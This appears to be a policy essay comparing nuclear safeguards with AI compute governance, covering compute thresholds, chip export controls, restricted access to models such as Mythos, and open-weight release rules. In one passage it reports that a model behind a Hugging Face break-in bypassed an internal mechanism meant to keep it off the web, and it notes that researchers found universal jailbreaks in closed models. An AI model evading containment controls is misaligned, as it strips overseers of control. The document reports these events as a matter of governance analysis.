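The basic unit of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary gives these amounts, along with the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else is ready.

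| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other unused forms, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Iran's last verified stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits the IAEA director's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs.

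A bomb can contain less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect plutonium sites about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

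The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero. In plants that process powders, liquids or gases, small measurement errors add up. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% at enrichment plants and 1% at plants that separate plutonium. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, surveillance and environmental samples.

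Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that safeguards are meant to detect a violation early enough for other governments to step in, not to physically stop a state. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. It currently can't do this in Iran, where inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025.

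### Centrifuges and the Khan network

Nuclear technology became harder to control when the gas centrifuge replaced the enrichment method used at Oak Ridge. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Wood and colleagues report that even early centrifuges can reach weapons-grade enrichment in 30 to 40 stages, whereas the old method took thousands. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant, compared with 10,000 for the old plants. It leaks so little gas that nobody could detect the leak from more than a few kilometres away. Kemp writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 might have cost as little as $20 million.

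Centrifuges can also produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to 4.5% for reactor fuel takes slightly more than two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90% for weapons, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. A plant can feed its reactor fuel back through the same machines and start producing weapons-grade uranium within days. The capacity that supplies one commercial reactor could produce enough for dozens of bombs a year.

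Iran kept its centrifuge programme secret for more than 15 years. Even when a country declares a plant, inspectors may be unable to reach it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

The designs spread through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced centrifuge designs while translating them. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978. Khan later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya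 and North Korea. *NONPROLIFERATION* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2005) describes his network as a "one-stop shop" that also offered customers technical advice.

But copying designs was not enough for Libya. In 2000 it ordered components for 10,000 centrifuges, or a million parts at about 100 per centrifuge. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying components for 1,000 of them, and two months later Libya gave up its programme. It had been buying from Khan for six years and had blueprints for a weapon, but no bomb. Kemp says in MIT News that the technology has become "surprisingly easy" but that a state must still be able to run a research programme, which Libya apparently couldn't do.

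*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and argues that policy should therefore focus on why states want weapons. If the paper is right, few states have nuclear weapons partly because few have tried hard to get them. That would weaken nuclear history as evidence that AI can be controlled through its supply chain, because almost every government and large company wants advanced AI.

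### Where compute resembles uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling compute. It compares chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants and trained models to enriched uranium. It argues that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI, and rates each input and the finished model on four properties.

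| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

**Detectability.** Large data centres use a lot of land and power. The 185,000 chips in the billion-dollar example would draw about 236 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine. Only around 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. But the $1 million spender's 185 chips would draw only 0.24 megawatts, about as much as 200 American homes, and would be no easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Data centres can also be underground, and finding one doesn't reveal what is being trained there.

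**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm.

**Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Sastry and colleagues suggest that serial numbers and tamper-proofing, which help track nuclear material, could also help track chips.

Compute is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because its supply is more concentrated. A single company dominates some steps in making advanced chips, whereas each type of dual-use equipment on the main international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

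Sastry and colleagues also say where the analogy fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they detect uranium. Nuclear institutions took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises. But no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon, and Sastry and colleagues think the control system is part of the reason.

The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, which provide about 13 billion chip-hours a year. If safeguards inspectors could account for all but 1% of those hours, the remaining 130 million would, by a rough calculation, be worth almost $300 million, enough for nearly three of the $100 million spender's training runs. Using every chip, the same data centre could complete the $1 billion run in about 12 days, so a monthly inspection might come too late. Inspectors would need continuous records from the machines.

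### Critical mass and the returns to compute

A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of fissile material, because in a small piece too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another atom. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n rounds, the reaction has changed by a factor of k^n. After 50 rounds, it falls to about half a per cent of its starting rate if k is 0.9, but grows more than a hundredfold if k is 1.1. The minimum, called the critical mass, is the amount at which k reaches 1, and it depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings.

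AI has no equivalent of the critical mass that a nuclear bomb requires. Capability rises smoothly with compute, so a developer whose budget falls short of the frontier can still train a useful model. At the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for task length, a model trained with half the compute completes tasks 73% as long, and one trained with a tenth of the compute completes tasks 35% as long.

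Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability over time, but a bomb still takes about as much enriched uranium as it used to. Centrifuges only made the uranium much cheaper to produce. According to a history that Moore quotes, the IAEA's figure of 25 kg hasn't changed since 1980. If the amount needed had fallen 2.8-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume for the effect of better algorithms on compute, 25 kg would have become about 145 grams after five years, which is too little for inspectors to track across the world's nuclear industry.

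*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* quotes Emilio Segrè, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, on the role of luck in the project. He said all the planning would have come to nothing if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Those quantities are fixed by nature, but researchers are constantly working to reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability.

At any one moment, a threshold capability is more like nuclear technology, because a cheaper model may not reach the threshold. But a model that usually fails can still be dangerous, and the price of reaching the threshold keeps falling.

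### Copying a finished model

Sastry and colleagues regard the release of model weights as a significant limit of the analogy, because it has no exact equivalent in nuclear history. Published weights are the finished product, whereas someone with a published bomb design would still need fissile material.

Copying is also very fast. Sending Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over six hours, and the sender would still have the original. Libya spent six years buying physical parts, and the authorities had to stop only one ship to expose the trade. A model sent over a network would involve no shipment for customs officers to intercept.

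### The comparison with cryptography

Some critics of the nuclear analogy think cryptography is a better comparison. For about thirty years after the Second World War, governments had a near-monopoly on advanced encryption, partly because it required expensive machines. In 1943, one codebreaking machine cost the US Navy about $50,000, or roughly $1 million today.

In the late 1970s academic researchers published new encryption methods, including RSA, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The US government tried to restrict RSA and failed. Sastry and colleagues cite this case to show how hard algorithms are to control. Ordinary computers were still too slow to make much use of RSA. By the early 1990s computers were fast enough, and people could also share encryption software over the internet. By about 2000 the government's attempt to stop strong encryption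 from spreading had collapsed.

Like cryptography, AI is software with great commercial value, costs almost nothing to copy, and comes within reach of more people with each advance in computing. Slow computers held encryption back for over a decade, whereas AI gets cheaper through better algorithms as well as faster computers.

A few academics invented RSA encryption without much computing power, but nobody can train a billion-dollar model that way. Governments can therefore monitor training, an expensive physical stage that encryption never had. This makes nuclear control the more relevant comparison for the first training run, while cryptography is a better guide to what happens after a model is released or once training becomes cheap.

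The consequences of failed controls also differ. Strong encryption mostly protects people, and online banking depends on it, but if governments lost control of a capability that mainly helps attackers, the result could be disastrous.

### The dispute over civilian use

The most common objection to treating chips like uranium is that so many people use them for harmless work. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips have thousands of uses, and the same data centre might run a drug company's simulations and later train a dangerous model. To tell these uses apart, an inspector might have to examine the computation itself, along with trade secrets and private data.

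Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that an AI model that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real counterpart to enriched uranium or plutonium, though compute comes closest.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons, an analogy that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, rejects (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

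Defenders of chip controls reply that the controls would cover only a small part of the market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, say it targets data-centre chips and leaves out consumer and gaming hardware. *Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, an essay calling for much stricter limits, describes chips built for parallel processing as "the enriched uranium of AI" and argues that governments could restrict them without much harm to other industries. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing, mainly to protect privacy.

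A narrow scope answers much of the privacy objection, because inspectors would never visit a household with a gaming computer. But the exempt hardware keeps improving, and a single gaming card can already run models about as good as the best of a year earlier. Sastry and colleagues accept that many risky capabilities will eventually be within reach of "ungovernable" compute. They want society to use more powerful, governable compute to build defences before that happens. The privacy objection is also stronger for running models than for training them, since relatively few organisations need 185,000 chips for a single job.

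### What to check for a given capability

How far nuclear experience applies varies from one AI capability to another. These are the features to verify.

| Feature | What to find out | When nuclear-style control is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scale | How many chips, and how much power, the cheapest route takes | A small, specialised model is enough |
| Minimum | Whether a model well below the frontier can still do harm | A low success rate is already dangerous |
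| Stability | How fast the compute needed is falling | Smaller spenders can afford it before defences are ready |
| Copying | Whether weights with the capability are public or poorly guarded | Anyone can download or steal them |
| Civil use | Whether inspectors can recognise dangerous training without reading private data | It looks the same as ordinary work |
| Supply | How many companies make the necessary chips | Consumer chips or new suppliers will do |
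| Timing | Whether inspectors can detect a training run before it ends | The run takes less time than the gap between inspections |
| Demand | How many actors want the capability, and how badly | It comes with general abilities that everyone wants |

It makes sense to consider copying first, because limits on training can't restrict access to a model whose weights are already public, however many chips it took to train.

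## Choosing a control that fits the estimates

Governments and developers can intervene when somebody buys chips, trains a model, sells access to it or publishes its weights. Each control delays some spenders more than others, and each has drawbacks even if it fails. An official can work out roughly how much time a control would add from estimates of the returns to compute, how long spenders already have to wait, and the chance of copying.

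### Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which according to LexBlog took effect on 1 January 2026, sets it at 10^26. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold as California's but takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026.

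KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that all three states require developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the operations used for fine-tuning count towards the total in California and New York.

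A compute threshold relies on the dangerous models being the ones that take the most compute to train. In the billion-dollar example this is true at first, but as algorithms improve, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The table shows how large a training run each spender needs on the day it catches up, if it doesn't use distillation.

| Spender | Catches up after | Operations needed by then | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
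|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | – | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million | 1.7 years | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| $10 million | 3.4 years | 1.2 × 10^25 | Barely | No |
| $1 million | 5.1 years | 2 × 10^24 | No | No |

California's threshold covers only the first developer. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, the $10 million spender's run also falls below the EU's threshold.

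A threshold is failing when models below it do as well on dangerous tasks as models above it. Kimi K2.5 is already a warning sign. It nearly matched GPT-5 in general ability, although Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was below both thresholds.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, predicted this kind of failure. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Better data, fine-tuning and extra inference compute can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. She also argues that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that the laws she examined are so vague about how to count operations that developers could exploit them.

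That example is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. But Mertens and colleagues measured efficiency differences of up to 41-fold within a single company, which supports Hooker's general point.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) accepts that training compute is an imprecise measure of risk, but defends it as a filter that tells regulators which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a regulator can verify it afterwards, and the filter spares universities and small companies from closer scrutiny. The paper also recommends that every threshold come with a procedure for updating it. In California, for example, the Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year.

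Whether a compute cutoff should rise or fall over time depends on the harm. Hooker would replace the fixed cutoff with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and combine it with other measures in a risk index. A percentile of training compute would rise as the largest runs grew, which suits a harm that depends on the lead, because the regulator keeps watching the strongest models. For a threshold capability, such as help with a known pathogen, the cutoff has to fall. Lowering it from 10^26 by a factor of 2.8 a year would bring it to 1.3 × 10^25 after two years. A run of that size would cost around $16 million on the cheaper chips of that time, so the regulator would have many more companies to supervise.

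### Chip export controls

Export controls make chips scarcer or more expensive for particular buyers. The United States first restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. If a control multiplies the price of compute by x, the catch-up formula adds

extra wait = ln(x) / ln(g)

With g = 3.92, doubling the price adds six months to a buyer's wait, and a fivefold increase adds 14 months. A stricter control might stop the buyer's hardware from improving at all. Progress would then come only from algorithms, so g would fall to 2.8 and the $10 million spender would wait 4.5 years instead of 3.4.

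Chinese developers have much less compute than the American leaders, often by a factor of ten or more. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from export controls, since these companies also have less money.

The effect on capability has been smaller than CNAS expected. It predicted that developers who couldn't buy better chips would lag by two to three years, but in 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were only two to ten months behind. The comparison is imperfect because CNAS was considering a case with no hardware progress at all, and Chinese companies may have obtained better chips by buying them indirectly or renting them abroad. They have also learned from stronger models. Whatever the reason, this control would fail if the gap in dangerous abilities stayed small despite a persistent gap in compute.

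Export controls are more useful where returns to compute are high and the harm depends on the lead. With an elasticity of 0.454 for task length, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can complete tasks only 35% as long. The controls also limit how many copies of a finished model a buyer can run. The $1 million spender's 185 chips could hold only four copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, although each copy can work on many tasks at once.

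China proposed its own controls in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft list covers 23 AI technologies and restricts the deployment of some models overseas. But it exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules keep these provisions, the controls will do little to slow the spread of capabilities through Chinese open-weight models.

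### Licences, audits and voluntary commitments

A licence would let a government refuse permission to train or sell a dangerous model. None of the three state laws goes that far, though Illinois's comes closest. A large developer there may not build or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, and from 2028 it must hire an independent auditor every year. These laws place duties on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered companies that supply compute, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. Those companies might notice a large run by an undeclared customer.

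The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four commitments: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

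The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

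President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start". Many of the practices already existed, and they don't always work. In August, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

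Both licences and voluntary agreements are easier to run when high returns to compute keep the number of frontier developers small. But the accord among the six companies doesn't bind a developer spending $100 million, which could have the capability within six months if distillation works well. Moonshot and Z.ai haven't signed it. Audits could still prevent accidents and thefts at the six companies, which is valuable while only they have the capability. The voluntary approach will have failed if the companies release models after auditors report serious faults in them.

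### Restricted access and the Mythos models

A developer can keep a model's weights private and decide who may use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model's launch date as 7 April 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It then charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

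Other developers soon caught up on some tests. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos had succeeded in three of ten, and no earlier model had completed the attack. Willison (2026) pointed out that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

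| Model | How people could get it | Time after Mythos Preview | Evidence that it was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General sale | 23 days or less | Completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 3 to 4 months | Completed the same attack, though less reliably |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | About 5 months | 160 on Epoch's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview |

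Models with similar scores didn't always have equal ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. In a later AISI test, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

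A single company's restriction may last only weeks because, under the catch-up formula, a rival with the same budget has no wait (r = 1, and ln(1) = 0). Restricted access therefore protects the public only as long as every other frontier developer holds back too. Still, OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5's users and block them, which nobody can do with Kimi K3. Anthropic's restriction delayed that kind of uncontrolled access by three to five months.

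On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and its general-release version, Fable 5. DW reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. By 27 June it had permission to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of more than 100 American companies and institutions (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). The administration hadn't explained publicly how it was choosing them. A few days later, the administration lifted the controls.

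By November, Anthropic was controlling access differently. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Mythos now costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price.

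This arrangement loses fewer benefits than closing the model to everyone else. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards hardly interfered with those tasks. The arrangement fails if users can regularly get Fable to do the blocked work, if an approved customer misuses Mythos, or if someone steals the weights.

### Rules on releasing weights

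A rule on open weights could delay a model's release, require a safety test or the removal of certain skills, or ban release. It matters most when a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, because releasing it then saves smaller spenders the most money.

Existing rules barely address this. The White House has a voluntary process for reviewing some frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it didn't cover open-source models as of summer 2026. Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford. In SaferAI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

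Closed models have weak safeguards too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in two models from xAI and Google. A company can fix a model it controls, but users of open weights can remove the safeguards and keep the altered copy.

Testing a model before its weights are released is feasible. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released. A binding rule could require tests during a gap like this and block the release of the weights if the model were too dangerous.

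A single developer outside the agreement is enough to defeat it. Any company with $100 million might reach the capability within six months to two years of the first developer, so an agreement among today's leaders would soon leave out some developers who have it. The agreement would also need to include China, whose companies release most of the leading open-weight models. A ban on all open-weight releases seems unlikely to hold, because those companies and their customers gain so much from openness. A rule covering only models that help people make pathogens has a better chance, because governments share the risk and most users would lose little.

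### Using the delay

In July 2026, AISI warned that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before open-weight models matched the hacking ability of that summer's closed models (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Whether such a window is long enough depends on how fast defenders can prepare.

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining dangerous flaws every two months. After a six-month delay, an eighth would be left, so a longer delay would add little. If they need a year to fix half, as they might with old hospital equipment, 71% would be left after six months and 9% after 3.4 years. It may therefore do more good to help hospitals install fixes faster than to extend the delay by a few months.

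Money has to go to the slow part of the work, which is getting software maintainers to check each repair and customers to install it. Usage credits like Anthropic's help with the earlier steps of finding flaws and drafting repairs. If attackers keep succeeding with flaws whose fixes were published months ago, the window is being wasted.

Against biological threats, governments can instead stockpile protective equipment, shorten the time needed to make a vaccine, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. These checks would still work after a model spreads, because someone following its instructions needs physical materials. Guarding the other inputs an attacker needs, as Sytsma advises, would also work then.

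Defence does not depend on an estimate of the returns to compute, so it is the safest choice when the estimates are poor. It is also the only choice that still helps after a capability has spread to everyone.

### A decision table

Three questions narrow the choice:

1. Does the harm depend on a fixed threshold or on the lead? A contest, such as breaking into a defended network, counts as a lead here.
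2. Are returns to compute high or low on the measure that matters for this harm? As a rough dividing line, returns are high if a tenth of the compute buys less than half the capability, which means an elasticity above 0.3.
3. Can others copy the capability, through open weights, theft or cheap distillation?

| Harm depends on | Returns | Can others copy it? | Main control | How long it might last |
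|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High | No | Licensing and a compute threshold that falls each year | Until smaller spenders can afford it |
| Threshold | Low | No | The same, but starting well below the first dangerous model | Less, because models that nearly reach the threshold may do harm |
| Threshold | Either | Yes | Defences and control of physical inputs, with a delay in release if there is still time | Until the first copy is available |
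| Lead | High | No | Export controls, plus audits and security at the frontier developers | As long as the budgets stay far apart |
| Lead | High | Yes | Early access to the newest model for defenders | The length of the lag, renewed with each new model |
| Lead | Low | Either | Defences, with few limits on training | Limits would buy little |

In the threshold rows, returns affect how dangerous a cheaper model is before it reaches the threshold, but not when it gets there. The answer to the third question can override the answers to the others, and it can change suddenly, so officials should prepare for the "yes" row even when they are relying on the "no" row.

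### The billion-dollar example, with and without release

Suppose the first model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, a threshold harm, costs $1 billion to train. The table shows how many years pass before each smaller spender has the same capability. If the model's answers are on sale, distillation cuts a smaller spender's training cost by a factor of five.

| Smaller spender | Open release after six months | No release, but answers on sale | No release, and restricted access | Restricted access, and no better chips |
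|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| $10 million | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| $1 million | 0.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

With open release, everyone has the model after six months, including people who could never have trained one. The $1 million spender gets it more than three years earlier than it otherwise would. Compute thresholds and export controls on training do not change that date unless they bind whoever publishes the weights. The third row of the decision table applies here. If the release hasn't happened yet, preventing or postponing it is worth more than any other control, and the government should also start checking DNA orders and preparing treatments at once. Six months is too short to finish a vaccine programme, though it may be enough to close some gaps in the supply of materials.

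Without open release, the first or second row applies, and there is time for several controls to work together. Keeping the dangerous answers off the market adds 1.2 years to every wait, because nobody can train on them. Safeguards like Fable's could do this without restricting the rest of the model. Freezing the smaller spenders' hardware adds another 0.5 to 1.6 years. The $100 million spender catches up first, so a licence that covered only billion-dollar runs would fail within two years. The government would need to bring that spender under the same rules early. The EU's threshold would do this, but California's wouldn't.

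These waits could turn out shorter if a second frontier developer sold the same answers without safeguards, or if somebody stole the weights. A cautious official would treat the longer waits as extra time to prepare, but would not count on getting all of it.

The result changes when the harm depends on the lead, for example in how long a hacking operation a model can carry out. Without release, an elasticity of 0.454 implies that the $10 million spender's own model initially handles tasks an eighth as long as the frontier model's. If the frontier model is released after six months, the spender gets a copy of it. By then, if frontier budgets have kept growing as before, the newest model handles tasks only 1.8 times as long as that copy does. A defender with the newest model keeps a much smaller advantage, and many defenders won't have that model.

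### What the controls cost

Restricting access to AI gives some companies or governments power over everyone else. If only a few companies may train the strongest models, they decide what others can use and face less competition. If a government approves each customer, it can favour its friends or punish a company it dislikes. Ordinary users can be affected quickly, as they were in the June suspension, when they lost Fable 5 because of the government's national security concerns. Clear criteria, a published list of reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

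Controls also keep useful tools from people who would do no harm. A small hospital that can't get Mythos may leave software flaws unfixed, and a foreign laboratory may lose months of work on a disease. These losses are hard to count but certain, while the harm a control prevents might never have happened. The case for strict limits is therefore much stronger for pathogens, where one successful attack could kill huge numbers of people, than for ordinary software flaws.

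The case for a restriction also weakens once an open-weight model has the same dangerous skill, because restricting the closed model then protects hardly anyone but has the same drawbacks as before. A restriction should therefore come with a test for when to end it. For Mythos Preview, the test could have been whether a freely downloadable model completed AISI's simulated corporate attack about as often. Within four months, Kimi K3 could complete the attack but was still well behind Mythos Preview, so by that test Anthropic had reason to widen access gradually and keep some limits in place.
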